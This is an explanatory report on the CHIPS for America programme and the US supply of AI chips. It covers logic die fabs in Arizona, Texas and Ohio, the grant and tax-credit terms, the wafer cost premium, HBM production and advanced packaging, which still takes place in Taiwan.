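# CHIPS for America and the US supply of AI chips

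## What an AI chip is made of, where it is made and what CHIPS paid for

CHIPS for America is a US government programme that pays companies to build chip factories in the United States. The US share of world chipmaking capacity fell from around 37% in 1990 to about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS Act to reverse the decline, with $39 billion for factories plus a tax credit. The Department of Commerce runs the $39 billion fund through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

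The programme covers many kinds of chips, including simple ones for cars and weapons. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). It is assembled from parts supplied by several companies, and a US factory for one part does not mean the others are made in the US.

### The parts of an accelerator

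Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, released in 2024, has a typical layout. Two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, sit at its centre. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print, and a fast link lets software treat the pair as one processor. Nvidia designs the dies but owns no factory, so it hires Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In its factories, or fabs, TSMC prints many dies at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Blackwell uses a 4-nanometre (4 nm) process. Chipmakers name each generation of process, or node, in nanometres, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip.

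Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic dies. Each stack is made of dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Because the stacks are so close, data reaches the logic dies very quickly. Without that speed, the logic dies would be idle much of the time. HBM also takes more factory capacity than standard DRAM, using three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security). Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American.

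Advanced packaging joins these parts closely enough for them to work as one processor. Nearly every major AI accelerator uses TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process for this. The finished package goes onto a circuit board with a conventional central processor, and the boards go into servers.

When the CHIPS Act passed, all of the silicon in Nvidia's top accelerator, the H100, came from Asia. TSMC made its single logic die in Taiwan and packaged it there with memory from South Korea. NIST's *Vision for Success* (2023), written by the office that runs the CHIPS programme, reported that no US fab made the most advanced logic or memory chips at commercial scale.

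Four years later, some logic die production has moved to the United States. TSMC's first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, makes 4 nm chips, including Blackwell dies. The newer Nvidia Vera Rubin and Google TPUv7 both need TSMC's 3 nm node. TSMC's CoWoS capacity is still in Taiwan. SK hynix and Samsung make their HBM dies in South Korea, and Micron makes its own in Taiwan and Japan. Server assembly, the easiest step to relocate, takes place in Taiwan, Mexico and, increasingly, Texas.

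### Why the concentration worries Washington

TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS, a share that includes its fabs in every country. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hunt, 2022), an earlier paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), measured capacity by location. It found that Taiwan had 85% of the world's capacity for 5 nm logic chips in 2021, South Korea had the other 15% and the United States had none. The United States also had 1.4% of DRAM capacity, compared with 49% in South Korea and 42% in China and Taiwan together.

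China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Hunt expected that the United States would probably lose access to all the chipmaking capacity there in a war over the island. According to a 2022 chip industry estimate, US output would fall by 11% if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, compared with a fall of about 4% in the recession of 2007–09. But that estimate covers chips of all kinds. Taiwan and China also hold close to two-thirds of the capacity for older logic chips, the kind used in cars and machinery, so a US supply of AI accelerators would prevent only part of the loss.

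By 2026 AI chips were in short supply even without a war. In 2024 and 2025 electricity for data centres was the most common limit on new AI computing, but CNAS concluded in May 2026 that chip production had become the tightest limit. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could make. Its 3 nm lines have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance, and customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more wafers from Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs chips for Google.

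Much of this evidence comes from executives, who have reasons to overstate demand, and Microsoft still named energy as its main worry in late 2025. But rental prices also suggest strong demand. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, although hardware of that age would normally have become much cheaper.

The shortage stems from 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the large memory makers spent less on new capacity than they had in 2022. A fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. US fabs will have no trouble finding customers, and buyers had already booked all of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before construction began. But companies with this much demand also have less need for a CHIPS subsidy to build fabs, although they may still need one to build them in the United States.

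### How the money reaches a factory

A company applies to Commerce for funding for a project. If officials think an award is reasonably likely, Commerce and the company sign a non-binding preliminary memorandum of terms. Commerce then examines the project's finances and plans, negotiates a final award and announces it. It pays nothing at that point, but pays in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of wafers.

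Each milestone has an expected date and a later due date. A company can miss the expected date without penalty, but it forfeits the payment if it misses the due date. The project as a whole also has a clawback date, after which Commerce may demand its money back. *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes these terms.

Commerce took sixteen months after the act to sign its first preliminary terms, in December 2023, and announced its first final award in September 2024. It then completed all seven awards that bear most directly on AI chips in the five weeks from 15 November to 20 December 2024, during the last months of the Biden administration. The table draws on the award list in NIST's *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success*, and Micron's later increase comes from the Congressional Research Service. All sums are maximums.

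| Company | Direct funding | Loan | Sites | What the award supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.865 billion | – | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | Leading-edge logic, with packaging in New Mexico |
| TSMC | $6.565 billion | $5 billion | Phoenix, Arizona | Three leading-edge logic fabs |
| Micron | $6.44 billion | – | Idaho, New York, Virginia | Advanced DRAM; older DRAM in Virginia |
| Samsung | $4.745 billion | – | Taylor and Austin, Texas | Two leading-edge logic fabs, a research fab and an expansion of the older Austin site |
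| SK hynix | $458 million | $500 million | West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging plant and research |
| Amkor | $407 million | – | Peoria, Arizona | Advanced packaging and testing |
| Absolics | $75 million | – | Covington, Georgia | Substrates for advanced packaging |

The seven awards total about $26.6 billion, more than four-fifths of the direct funding Commerce has committed. The three logic makers account for $19.2 billion of that total. The awards to SK hynix, Amkor and Absolics, all for packaging, add up to $940 million. Not all of the $19.2 billion supports AI logic, because leading-edge fabs also make processors for phones and PCs, and part of Samsung's award goes to older kinds of chip.

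### Where the emphasis fell

A handful of very large fabs received most of the CHIPS award money. About 59% of the funding went to leading-edge logic, about 20% to leading-edge memory and 10% to older types of chip, according to the Congressional Research Service. Leading-edge logic made up a smaller share of projects, nearly 40%, GAO reported in December 2025.

Borges, Deng and Heng of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) sorted the incentives by type of company in *Innovation Lightbulb*. They found that 95% had gone to firms that fabricate chips, with 50% going to companies that make their own designs, such as Intel and Micron, and 45% to foundries. Contract packaging and testing firms had received 3%. The method slightly understates packaging's share because it counts Intel's packaging work in New Mexico as fabrication, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter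 much. Borges and colleagues warned that chips from US fabs might still have to go abroad for packaging.

There was another $1.4 billion from a separate research programme for advanced packaging. Commerce has since cancelled or paused awards under that programme, as GAO found in August 2026, and has no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements for it.

The emphasis on logic was close to what Hunt had advised seven months before the act passed. Congress was then expected to provide $39 billion, with $2 billion reserved for older chips. Of the remaining $37 billion, Hunt wanted at least $23 billion, or 62%, to go to leading-edge logic, which would pay for two TSMC fabs, one Intel fab and one Samsung fab. Hunt divided the fabs among three companies because a design made for one company's process cannot simply move to another's. A further $5–10 billion would attract one large DRAM fab,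 and the rest would go to older logic.

Commerce's 59% is close to Hunt's 62%, but Commerce's total is smaller, so its share comes to about $18 billion, some $5 billion below Hunt's minimum. Memory, at about $6 billion, is within Hunt's range. Commerce also gave its largest grant to Intel, whereas Hunt would have given TSMC twice as many fabs as any other company. That difference is significant for AI chips because Nvidia, AMD and other designers rely on TSMC's processes for their logic dies.

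In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, Hunt calculated that four fabs would meet all US demand for leading-edge logic chips through about 2027. At the time, most of the leading-edge chips that Americans bought went into consumer electronics. Production of AI computing power has since grown more than threefold a year, so the same four fabs would now meet a much smaller share of US demand.

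### What changed in 2025

In March 2025 President Trump urged Congress to scrap the CHIPS Act, arguing that tariffs would do more to bring factories to the country. Congress kept the act, and the administration began renegotiating the awards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June that a federal contribution of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate than the existing terms. Few projects met that standard. Samsung's award, for instance, was 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment.

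TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4% of planned investment by promising to invest more, without giving up any money. TSMC's grant had been about 10% of a $65 billion plan. When the company raised the plan to $165 billion, the same grant was just under 4% of it. Micron also received an extra $275 million. It is hard to say how much of the new investment the renegotiation produced, since TSMC had strong commercial reasons to expand. When the company brought forward its second Arizona fab, one of its executives credited customers' demand for AI. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly reduced or withdrawn.

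Intel's award changed far more in August 2025, when the government took a 9.9% stake in the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time. In return, the government agreed to release the $5.7 billion still unpaid from Intel's factory award, plus $3.2 billion from a related programme for secure military chips. It may buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. Intel's chief financial officer described the arrangement as a deterrent to selling that business.

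In the amendment, the government gave up its leverage over what Intel builds. Commerce removed every milestone that Intel had not yet reached, and Intel no longer has to report progress against the old ones. Commerce also agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so all six projects became complete on paper the day the amendment took effect, according to GAO. One of the sites is in Ohio, where Intel had postponed the opening of its new fab from 2026 to 2030 a few months earlier.

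By April 2026, the Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion of CHIPS money, about 42% of the direct funding it had awarded by then. Intel received 60% of the money paid out. The other companies had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates, and had 125 left. New awards have moved away from computing. The nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 are for magnets, metals and power electronics.

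### The tax credit and its deadline

The Section 48D credit may well be worth more to chipmakers than the grants. It refunds a share of what a company spends building and equipping a US chip factory. The share was 25% in the original act, and Congress raised it to 35% in the 2025 budget law. The credit does not depend on an award from Commerce, although officials took it into account when they set the grants. If half of TSMC's $165 billion qualified, the credit would come to about $29 billion, more than four times TSMC's grant.

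To qualify for the credit, a company must begin construction by 31 December 2026. A fab already under construction keeps the credit even if it opens years later, so the risk of missing out falls mainly on factories that companies have announced but not started building.

Congress had not extended the deadline by late November 2026. On 19 November, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host Samsung's and TSMC's fabs, introduced a bill to extend it by five years, Park Ji-eun reported in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (2026). The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders had already promised in *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* to work for an extension. An earlier proposal would also widen the credit to cover chipmaking materials, according to Thomson Reuters.

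Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the CHIPS Act tax credit to last until 2032. He argues that because choosing a site, obtaining permits and building a fab take years, a long guarantee attracts more investment than a high rate that soon runs out. Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute would let the credit lapse, and in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026) he calls it a subsidy for data centres and the AI buildout. The disagreement depends on whether chipmakers would build their next fabs in the United States without the credit, when AI companies are already competing for every wafer.

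## Logic dies: which US fabs can make AI chips

To make an AI chip's logic dies, a US fab must be in volume production, which means shipping wafers to customers every month. It must also run the node that the chip's designers chose, because moving a design to another node means redoing much of the engineering. Finally, it must have capacity available for the designer, since other customers may have booked all of it. Announcements of "American-made" AI chips often cover only one or two of these three conditions.

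### TSMC's Arizona fabs

Only the first of TSMC's Phoenix fabs is producing chips. It has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, and its yields (the share of dies that work) are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

The second fab will make 3 nm chips. TSMC finished the building in 2025 and aims to start volume production in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). C. C. Wei narrowed the target to the third quarter on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, when the company was installing equipment. Production starts long after the building is finished because a company can need up to a year after installing equipment to qualify the production lines, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool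 Install* (2025). Customers must also check their own designs on the new line.

TSMC began building the third fab in 2025. It will run the 2 nm node and A16, a more advanced version that delivers power through the back of the wafer. The official target for production is the end of the decade. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Monica Chen, 2026) reports that equipment is due to arrive in September 2027. If qualification again takes about a year, production looks possible in the second half of 2028. A fourth fab was in the early stages of construction by April 2026, according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (Phoenix Business Journal, 2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 and gave no production date.

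TSMC's Arizona fabs are well behind its fabs in Taiwan. TSMC started 3 nm volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before its target for Arizona, and 2 nm followed there in late 2025. Some of the lag is now required by law, because Taiwan's parliament passed a rule in 2025 that stops TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* explains. A14, the generation after 2 nm, is due in Taiwan in 2028. TSMC also plans to use it in Phoenix but has not said when.

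TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. At the December groundbreaking, Wei spoke of investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump then put the total at $365 billion. TSMC clarified the same day that it had already announced the $100 billion in July and that the official total "remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official still repeated the higher figure, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026).

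The $265 billion is a plan with no end date. TSMC lists six logic fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as under way, and describes the rest as an intention. The City of Phoenix counts the July addition as four more fabs for 2 nm or newer chips. But when analysts asked Wei about it in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he expected "probably" four or more plants, including packaging, on a schedule that would depend on the market. The CHIPS award covers only the first three fabs.

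TSMC may also build elsewhere in the United States. Wei said in October that a team was assessing sites in Texas, and that TSMC was in talks about TeraFab, a chip factory project started by Tesla and SpaceX. He insisted that TSMC would have to operate any plant it used there.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel's newest US fab, Fab 52 in Chandler, Arizona, meets the production condition. Intel began mass production there on its 18A process, roughly a 2 nm-class node, in October 2025, shortly before SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* appeared. Intel can therefore claim to be mass-producing chips in the US on a more advanced process than TSMC.

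The other two conditions are harder to meet. Intel launched 18A with its own processors, Panther Lake for laptops and Clearwater Forest for servers, neither of which is an AI accelerator. Nvidia, AMD and Google would have to rework their TSMC designs for 18A. When Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel, the two companies planned joint products but did not commit to moving production of Nvidia's GPUs to Intel's fabs.

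Intel has outside customers for 18A. Microsoft said in February 2024 that it would use the process for a chip of its own design, but did not say which one. That September, Amazon said it would use 18A for a "fabric" chip, the kind that links AI processors.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, has a large customer for an AI chip but has been slow to reach production. Samsung first aimed to open Taylor in 2024 and later moved the date to 2026. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, and Elon Musk said Taylor would make Tesla's AI6 chip, on Samsung's 2 nm process. Tesla wants AI6 for cars and robots as well as data centres, so only some of the output would count as AI accelerators in the sense used here. In November 2025 Musk hoped for volume production of AI6 in mid-2028.

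### Which designers use the US fabs

Nvidia has the strongest claim to an American logic die. It celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* in October 2025, and by August 2026 it described the fab as making Blackwell wafers "in volume". The die meets all three conditions. Nvidia's announcements don't give the share of all Blackwell wafers that come from Arizona.

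Logic dies for Rubin, the 3 nm generation after Blackwell, can't be made in the US until the second Arizona fab opens. Nvidia's account of its US manufacturing mentions Rubin in connection with a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese company Wistron is preparing to build the boards that carry the chips. Rubin boards assembled there will use logic dies from Taiwan. When the 3 nm fab opens, Nvidia could move production of some Rubin dies to Arizona, and perhaps some for Rubin Ultra, the version on its roadmap for late 2027. By then, Rubin would already have been on sale for about a year.

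AMD already has American-made server CPUs, but US production of its newest AI accelerator depends on two more fabs. The server chips, called EPYC, are central processors (CPUs), which run general software. GeekRadar reports that AMD has validated the fifth EPYC generation in Phoenix and plans to make the sixth there on the 2 nm process, but gives no date. At the December ceremony, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had shipped millions of Arizona-made processors (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The newest accelerator, the MI455X, combines 2 nm and 3 nm dies (智东西, 2026, *全球首颗2nm GPU来了！苏姿丰甩出“最强AI机架”，CPU性能干翻英伟达*), and Arizona makes neither in volume yet.

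The large cloud companies design accelerators too, and less is public about where they come from:

| Company | What is confirmed | What is only reported or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUv7 needs TSMC's 3 nm node | Could move to Arizona from 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium3 uses TSMC's 3 nm node; Intel is to make a fabric chip on 18A | Could move Trainium to Arizona from 2027 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 uses TSMC's 3 nm node; Intel is to make an unnamed chip on 18A | Press reports in October 2025 said a later Maia would use 18A |
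| Meta | An earlier MTIA accelerator used TSMC's 5 nm node | The first Arizona fab runs a closely related process |

The chief executive of Broadcom, Google's design partner, attended the December groundbreaking. That suggests interest in Arizona but is not evidence of an order.

All these companies also compete with Apple for the fab's capacity. Apple expects the first Arizona fab to make more than 100 million chips for it in 2026, for iPhones, iPads and watches. That count allows a rough estimate of Apple's share of the fab. A 4 nm iPhone processor measures a little over 110 square millimetres, so a wafer yields around 500 working chips. If every Apple chip were that size, Apple would need some 200,000 wafers a year, or nearly 17,000 a month. Watch chips are much smaller, so the real mix might need only half as many wafers. In 2020 TSMC planned the fab for 20,000 wafers a month. Even if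 capacity has since grown by half, Apple probably takes somewhere between a quarter and a little over half of it.

### What a wafer costs in Arizona

Estimates of the extra cost of making a wafer in the United States range from under 10% to about 50%. The highest came from TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, who said in 2022 that chips cost about 50% more to make there. In 2025 the research firm TechInsights put the extra cost of processing a wafer in Arizona below 10%. Su, whose company AMD is a TSMC customer, said in July 2025 that AMD's Arizona chips cost between 5% and 20% more.

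The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Chang spoke before the Phoenix fab had opened and drew on TSMC's long experience of a small, older plant in Washington state. TechInsights looked at the cost of processing wafers in a working fab. Equipment makes up more than two-thirds of that cost, and a lithography machine costs about the same in Phoenix as in Taiwan. Modern fabs are so automated that labour accounts for less than 2%, so higher American wages matter little. But building a fab takes longer and costs more in the United States, and a company has to recover the difference over the life of the fab. A small site also spreads its fixed costs over fewer wafers, so the gap should narrow as the Arizona site grows.

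TSMC's accounts show that it can afford the gap. The company expects its new overseas fabs to take 2–3 percentage points off its gross margin in their early years and 3–4 points later, and that margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The estimate covers fabs in Japan and Germany as well as Arizona. The Arizona subsidiary's profits have been uneven, falling from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million (a little over $1 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). Investors expected the cost of equipping the second fab to reduce profits further.

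The difference hardly matters to the buyer of an AI chip. If a 4 nm wafer costs $18,000, in line with industry estimates, and yields 48 good Blackwell dies, enough for 24 GPUs, the logic silicon in each GPU costs $750. A 20% premium adds $150 to a product that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, priced at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024. Even Chang's 50% premium would add only $375. A phone maker, with thinner margins and far more units, has more reason to care. Capacity is so scarce that AI companies have good reason to take American wafers at almost any premium yet proposed.

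### Subsidy, tariffs or demand

There are three competing explanations for all this building. Mike Schmidt and Todd Fisher, who led the CHIPS office as its director and chief investment officer, credit the awards. They make their case in Factory Settings, a project of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Trump administration credits tariffs and its trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC mostly credits its customers. The order of events helps in judging between these explanations.

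| Date | TSMC's plan for Arizona | US policy at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | One fab, $12 billion | No CHIPS Act |
| December 2022 | Two fabs, $40 billion | Act four months old, no awards |
| April 2024 | Three fabs, $65 billion | Preliminary terms of TSMC's award |
| March 2025 | $165 billion in total | Threat of chip tariffs, no new grant |
| July 2026 | $265 billion in total | Trade deal with Taiwan, 35% tax credit |

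The case that the subsidy made a difference is strongest for the third fab, which TSMC announced together with its preliminary award. There is also evidence for the second fab, since Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in January 2024 that its technology depended partly on how much support Washington gave. TSMC announced its original plan in 2020, before the act, but was already counting on federal help.

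The grant explains much less of TSMC's expansion after April 2024. It is only 2.5% of the $265 billion plan, too little to explain a dozen plants. TSMC intends to spend $60–64 billion worldwide in 2026 alone, nearly ten times the grant. But the act also provides a tax credit, which grows with every dollar of qualifying investment. TSMC broke ground on its fifth fab 27 days before the credit's deadline for starting construction. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the credit mattered.

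The administration's claim rests on the two additions of $100 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* describes the July 2026 addition as a result of the January deal. Under that deal, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the United States, and Taiwan is to support another $250 billion for the wider supply chain. The deal also lets a Taiwanese company that is building US chip capacity import up to 2.5 times that capacity free of the national-security tariffs on chips. The allowance falls to 1.5 times once the fab is finished. This gives a company that makes most of its chips in Taiwan a strong reason to keep building in Arizona.

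The tariff in force when the two governments made the deal was much weaker than the broader one TSMC had reason to fear. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced AI chips but exempted those for US data centres, the main American buyers. The duty therefore gave data centres little direct reason to ask for dies made in Arizona. The effect of the threatened broader tariff is hard to measure, but it could have influenced the March 2025 commitment, ten months before the deal.

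The dates suggest that the deal doesn't explain the faster schedule. The second fab was due in 2026 when TSMC (2022) announced it, and the date had slipped to 2028 by the time NIST described the award. Wei brought it forward to 2027 on 15 January 2026, the day the two governments announced the deal. But he had said three months earlier that Arizona was speeding up, and TrendForce relayed reports of the new date in December. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported that Wei said American customers had pressed for an earlier start. He gave the same reason for the July 2026 investment, even in the Commerce Department's announcement. TSMC has a motive to credit customers, since shareholders would rather hear about them than about political pressure. Still, opening a 3 nm fab early makes commercial sense under any tariff if the fab can sell every wafer.

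Demand alone does not explain why TSMC is building in Arizona. The company is building 13 new plants in Taiwan over the next few years, against five or six overseas, and it could have put more of them in Taiwan, where it builds faster and more cheaply. Washington gave it reasons to build in Arizona, first with grants and a tax credit and then with tariffs, as did customers worried about relying on one island. Most plausibly, the CHIPS money helped to establish the site and secure its third fab, tariff pressure helped to steer later investment there, and AI demand set the pace. Nobody can say how many of the fabs TSMC would have built if one of these three had been missing.

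The case that the act fell short is stronger in Ohio and Texas than in Phoenix. Intel postponed its Ohio fab despite receiving the largest award. Samsung cut its Texas plans before signing its final award, and its Taylor fab missed its original opening date by at least two years. Both companies were offered subsidies but struggled to find customers. TSMC had customers, but more than four years after Congress passed the act, only its first Arizona fab was in production.

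## Memory and packaging: why Arizona silicon still goes to Taiwan

When a Blackwell wafer leaves TSMC's Phoenix fab, its logic dies are complete but have no memory and cannot connect to a circuit board. TSMC flies the wafer about 7,000 miles to Taiwan for packaging, as it does with all the chips it makes in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. US buyers therefore receive these GPUs as imports, even though the logic dies were made in Arizona.

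### What happens in Taiwan

Technicians test the dies and saw the wafer apart, and only the working dies go on to packaging. In the CoWoS process, machines first place two logic dies and eight HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. TSMC then mounts the interposer on a substrate, a small board of resin and copper that spreads the tiny connections out until they are wide enough to meet an ordinary circuit board. After a final test, the GPU is ready for a server.

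Blackwell needs an interposer because the wiring on a circuit board is far too coarse for the number of connections to its memory. Each HBM stack exchanges data over 1,024 lines, so eight stacks need 8,192. One bad joint can ruin two good logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so mistakes at this stage are expensive, and TSMC has spent more than a decade learning to avoid them.

TSMC could do this work in Phoenix, but it would need a factory separate from its fab there, with its own cleanroom, bonding and grinding machines, and engineers who know the process. It would also need HBM and substrates, which come from Asia. *Re-Shoring Advanced Semiconductor Packaging*, a 2022 CSET paper by John VerWey, explains that chip companies moved packaging to Asia decades ago because it was labour-intensive and added little value. Advanced packaging is expensive and complex, but it developed in the same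 places.

When demand for AI chips grew rapidly, TSMC expanded where it already had people and suppliers. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported that TSMC has packaging plants in six parts of Taiwan and planned to increase CoWoS capacity by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At that rate, capacity would grow about nineteenfold in five years. TSMC is also adding three plants at one science park in Chiayi, according to The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi*.

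Flying the wafers to Taiwan costs very little. A standard carrier holds 25 wafers, enough for about 600 Blackwell GPUs worth $18–24 million at the prices Huang quoted in 2024. A few days in transit hardly matter when making a wafer takes months. The detour matters because in a war or blockade, the Phoenix fab could keep making logic dies but nobody could turn them into Blackwell GPUs.

### From the package to the data centre

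Taiwanese companies also build most of the servers, and they have moved much of that work to North America. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* (IELP Blog, 2026) estimates that Mexico now supplies 40% of US server imports, second only to Taiwan. But Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose 146% in the year to June 2026, and S&P Global (2026) found that servers led the increase. Some of the servers Mexico exports to the US probably arrive in Mexico from Taiwan partly built.

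Foxconn is building a factory in Houston, Texas, for the trays that hold Nvidia's GPUs, and Wistron will assemble and test systems in Fort Worth. Both will receive GPUs packaged in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's plan to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years depends mostly on this assembly work. The $500 billion is the value of the finished equipment, including the imported GPUs.

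Packaging chips in Taiwan also complicates tariffs. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* reports that chips account for about 54 cents of every dollar spent on US data centres, and argues that broad chip tariffs conflict with the administration's wish to build data centres quickly. If Washington ended the exemption for data centres, the duty could also fall on GPUs with Arizona dies, because they come back from Taiwan after packaging.

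### How HBM is made

To make HBM, a manufacturer prints DRAM dies on a wafer, etches thousands of tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with copper so signals can pass vertically. It grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair and cuts out the dies. It then stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, which manages the flow of data between the memory and the processor.

HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, for two reasons. Its copper connections and extra circuits for moving data take up space, so each die stores less for its size. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one fault can spoil the whole stack. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of being attached correctly, only about 78% of stacks will work. If HBM needed twice the silicon per gigabyte and faults left the manufacturer with two-thirds as much memory to sell, each gigabyte would take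 three times as many wafers.

Most of the silicon in an AI chip is memory. A Blackwell GPU has two logic dies and 64 or 96 DRAM dies, depending on the version. A logic die measures about 800 square millimetres and a DRAM die roughly 100, so logic makes up at most a fifth of the silicon. Even when both logic dies come from Phoenix, at least four-fifths of the silicon comes from Asia.

### Stacking memory in Indiana, making it in Idaho

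No US plant makes or stacks HBM today. SK hynix and Micron both have CHIPS awards for memory projects, but one project covers making the memory and the other covers stacking it.

SK hynix will stack HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana, using DRAM dies from South Korea. It held a groundbreaking ceremony on 27 August 2026 for the plant, which will cost more than $4 billion. When Commerce made the award, NIST said mass production would start in the second half of 2028. SK hynix now expects to finish the cleanroom in October 2028 and start mass production in the second half of 2029, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion packaging facility in Indiana* (2026). The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana* puts the start of mass production in the third quarter of 2029.

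The plant will make HBM4E, the generation after the HBM4 that SK hynix sells now, and will process several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year, as Kwon reported in *SK하이닉스, 美서 HBM 첫 생산…인디애나팹 2029년 가동* (2026). It will not add to the world's supply of DRAM dies. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030, according to CNAS, and only new DRAM fabs can end it. The stacks will also contain Taiwanese parts, since SK hynix turned to TSMC for the base dies of its HBM4 generation.

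Micron expects the first wafer from its first Idaho DRAM fab in mid-2027, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in July 2026. Volume production will come later, and customers will still have to approve the memory, so large shipments are more likely in 2028. Micron has also started work on its first New York DRAM fab, which it had expected to supply chips from about 2030. It already makes DRAM in Manassas, Virginia, but that plant mostly serves buyers of older memory, such as carmakers and defence contractors.

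In July 2026 Micron raised its planned US investment to more than $250 billion through 2035. Its long-term goal is to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, as Joseph Chen reported in *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (2026). Micron is also investing $500 million in GlobalWafers' plant in Sherman, Texas, which makes blank 300-millimetre wafers, and has signed a ten-year supply deal with GlobalWafers, according to James's *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (2026).

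Micron stacks its HBM in Asia. It said in 2025 that it planned to bring HBM packaging to the United States too, but it gave no opening date. Until that packaging begins, DRAM dies made in Idaho will have to cross the Pacific to be stacked into HBM, much as logic dies made in Phoenix now cross it for packaging.

### Who will package AI chips in the United States

Amkor, an American company that packages chips for other firms, is due to open the first of the new packaging plants. It broke ground in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025, plans to finish the first building in mid-2027 and expects to start production in early 2028. Apple and Nvidia are its lead customers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.* (2026) reported that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging and testing from Amkor. The agreement means TSMC can offer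 customers packaging in Arizona before it opens its own packaging plant there.

Demand for the Peoria plant is strong. In July Nvidia agreed to pay Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand packaging and testing in the United States, nearly four times Amkor's CHIPS grant (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*). By September customers had committed to more than the first phase could handle, and Amkor raised its planned investment from $7 billion to $12 billion. The second phase will almost triple the cleanroom space, but construction will not begin until late 2027 and should finish by the end of 2029.

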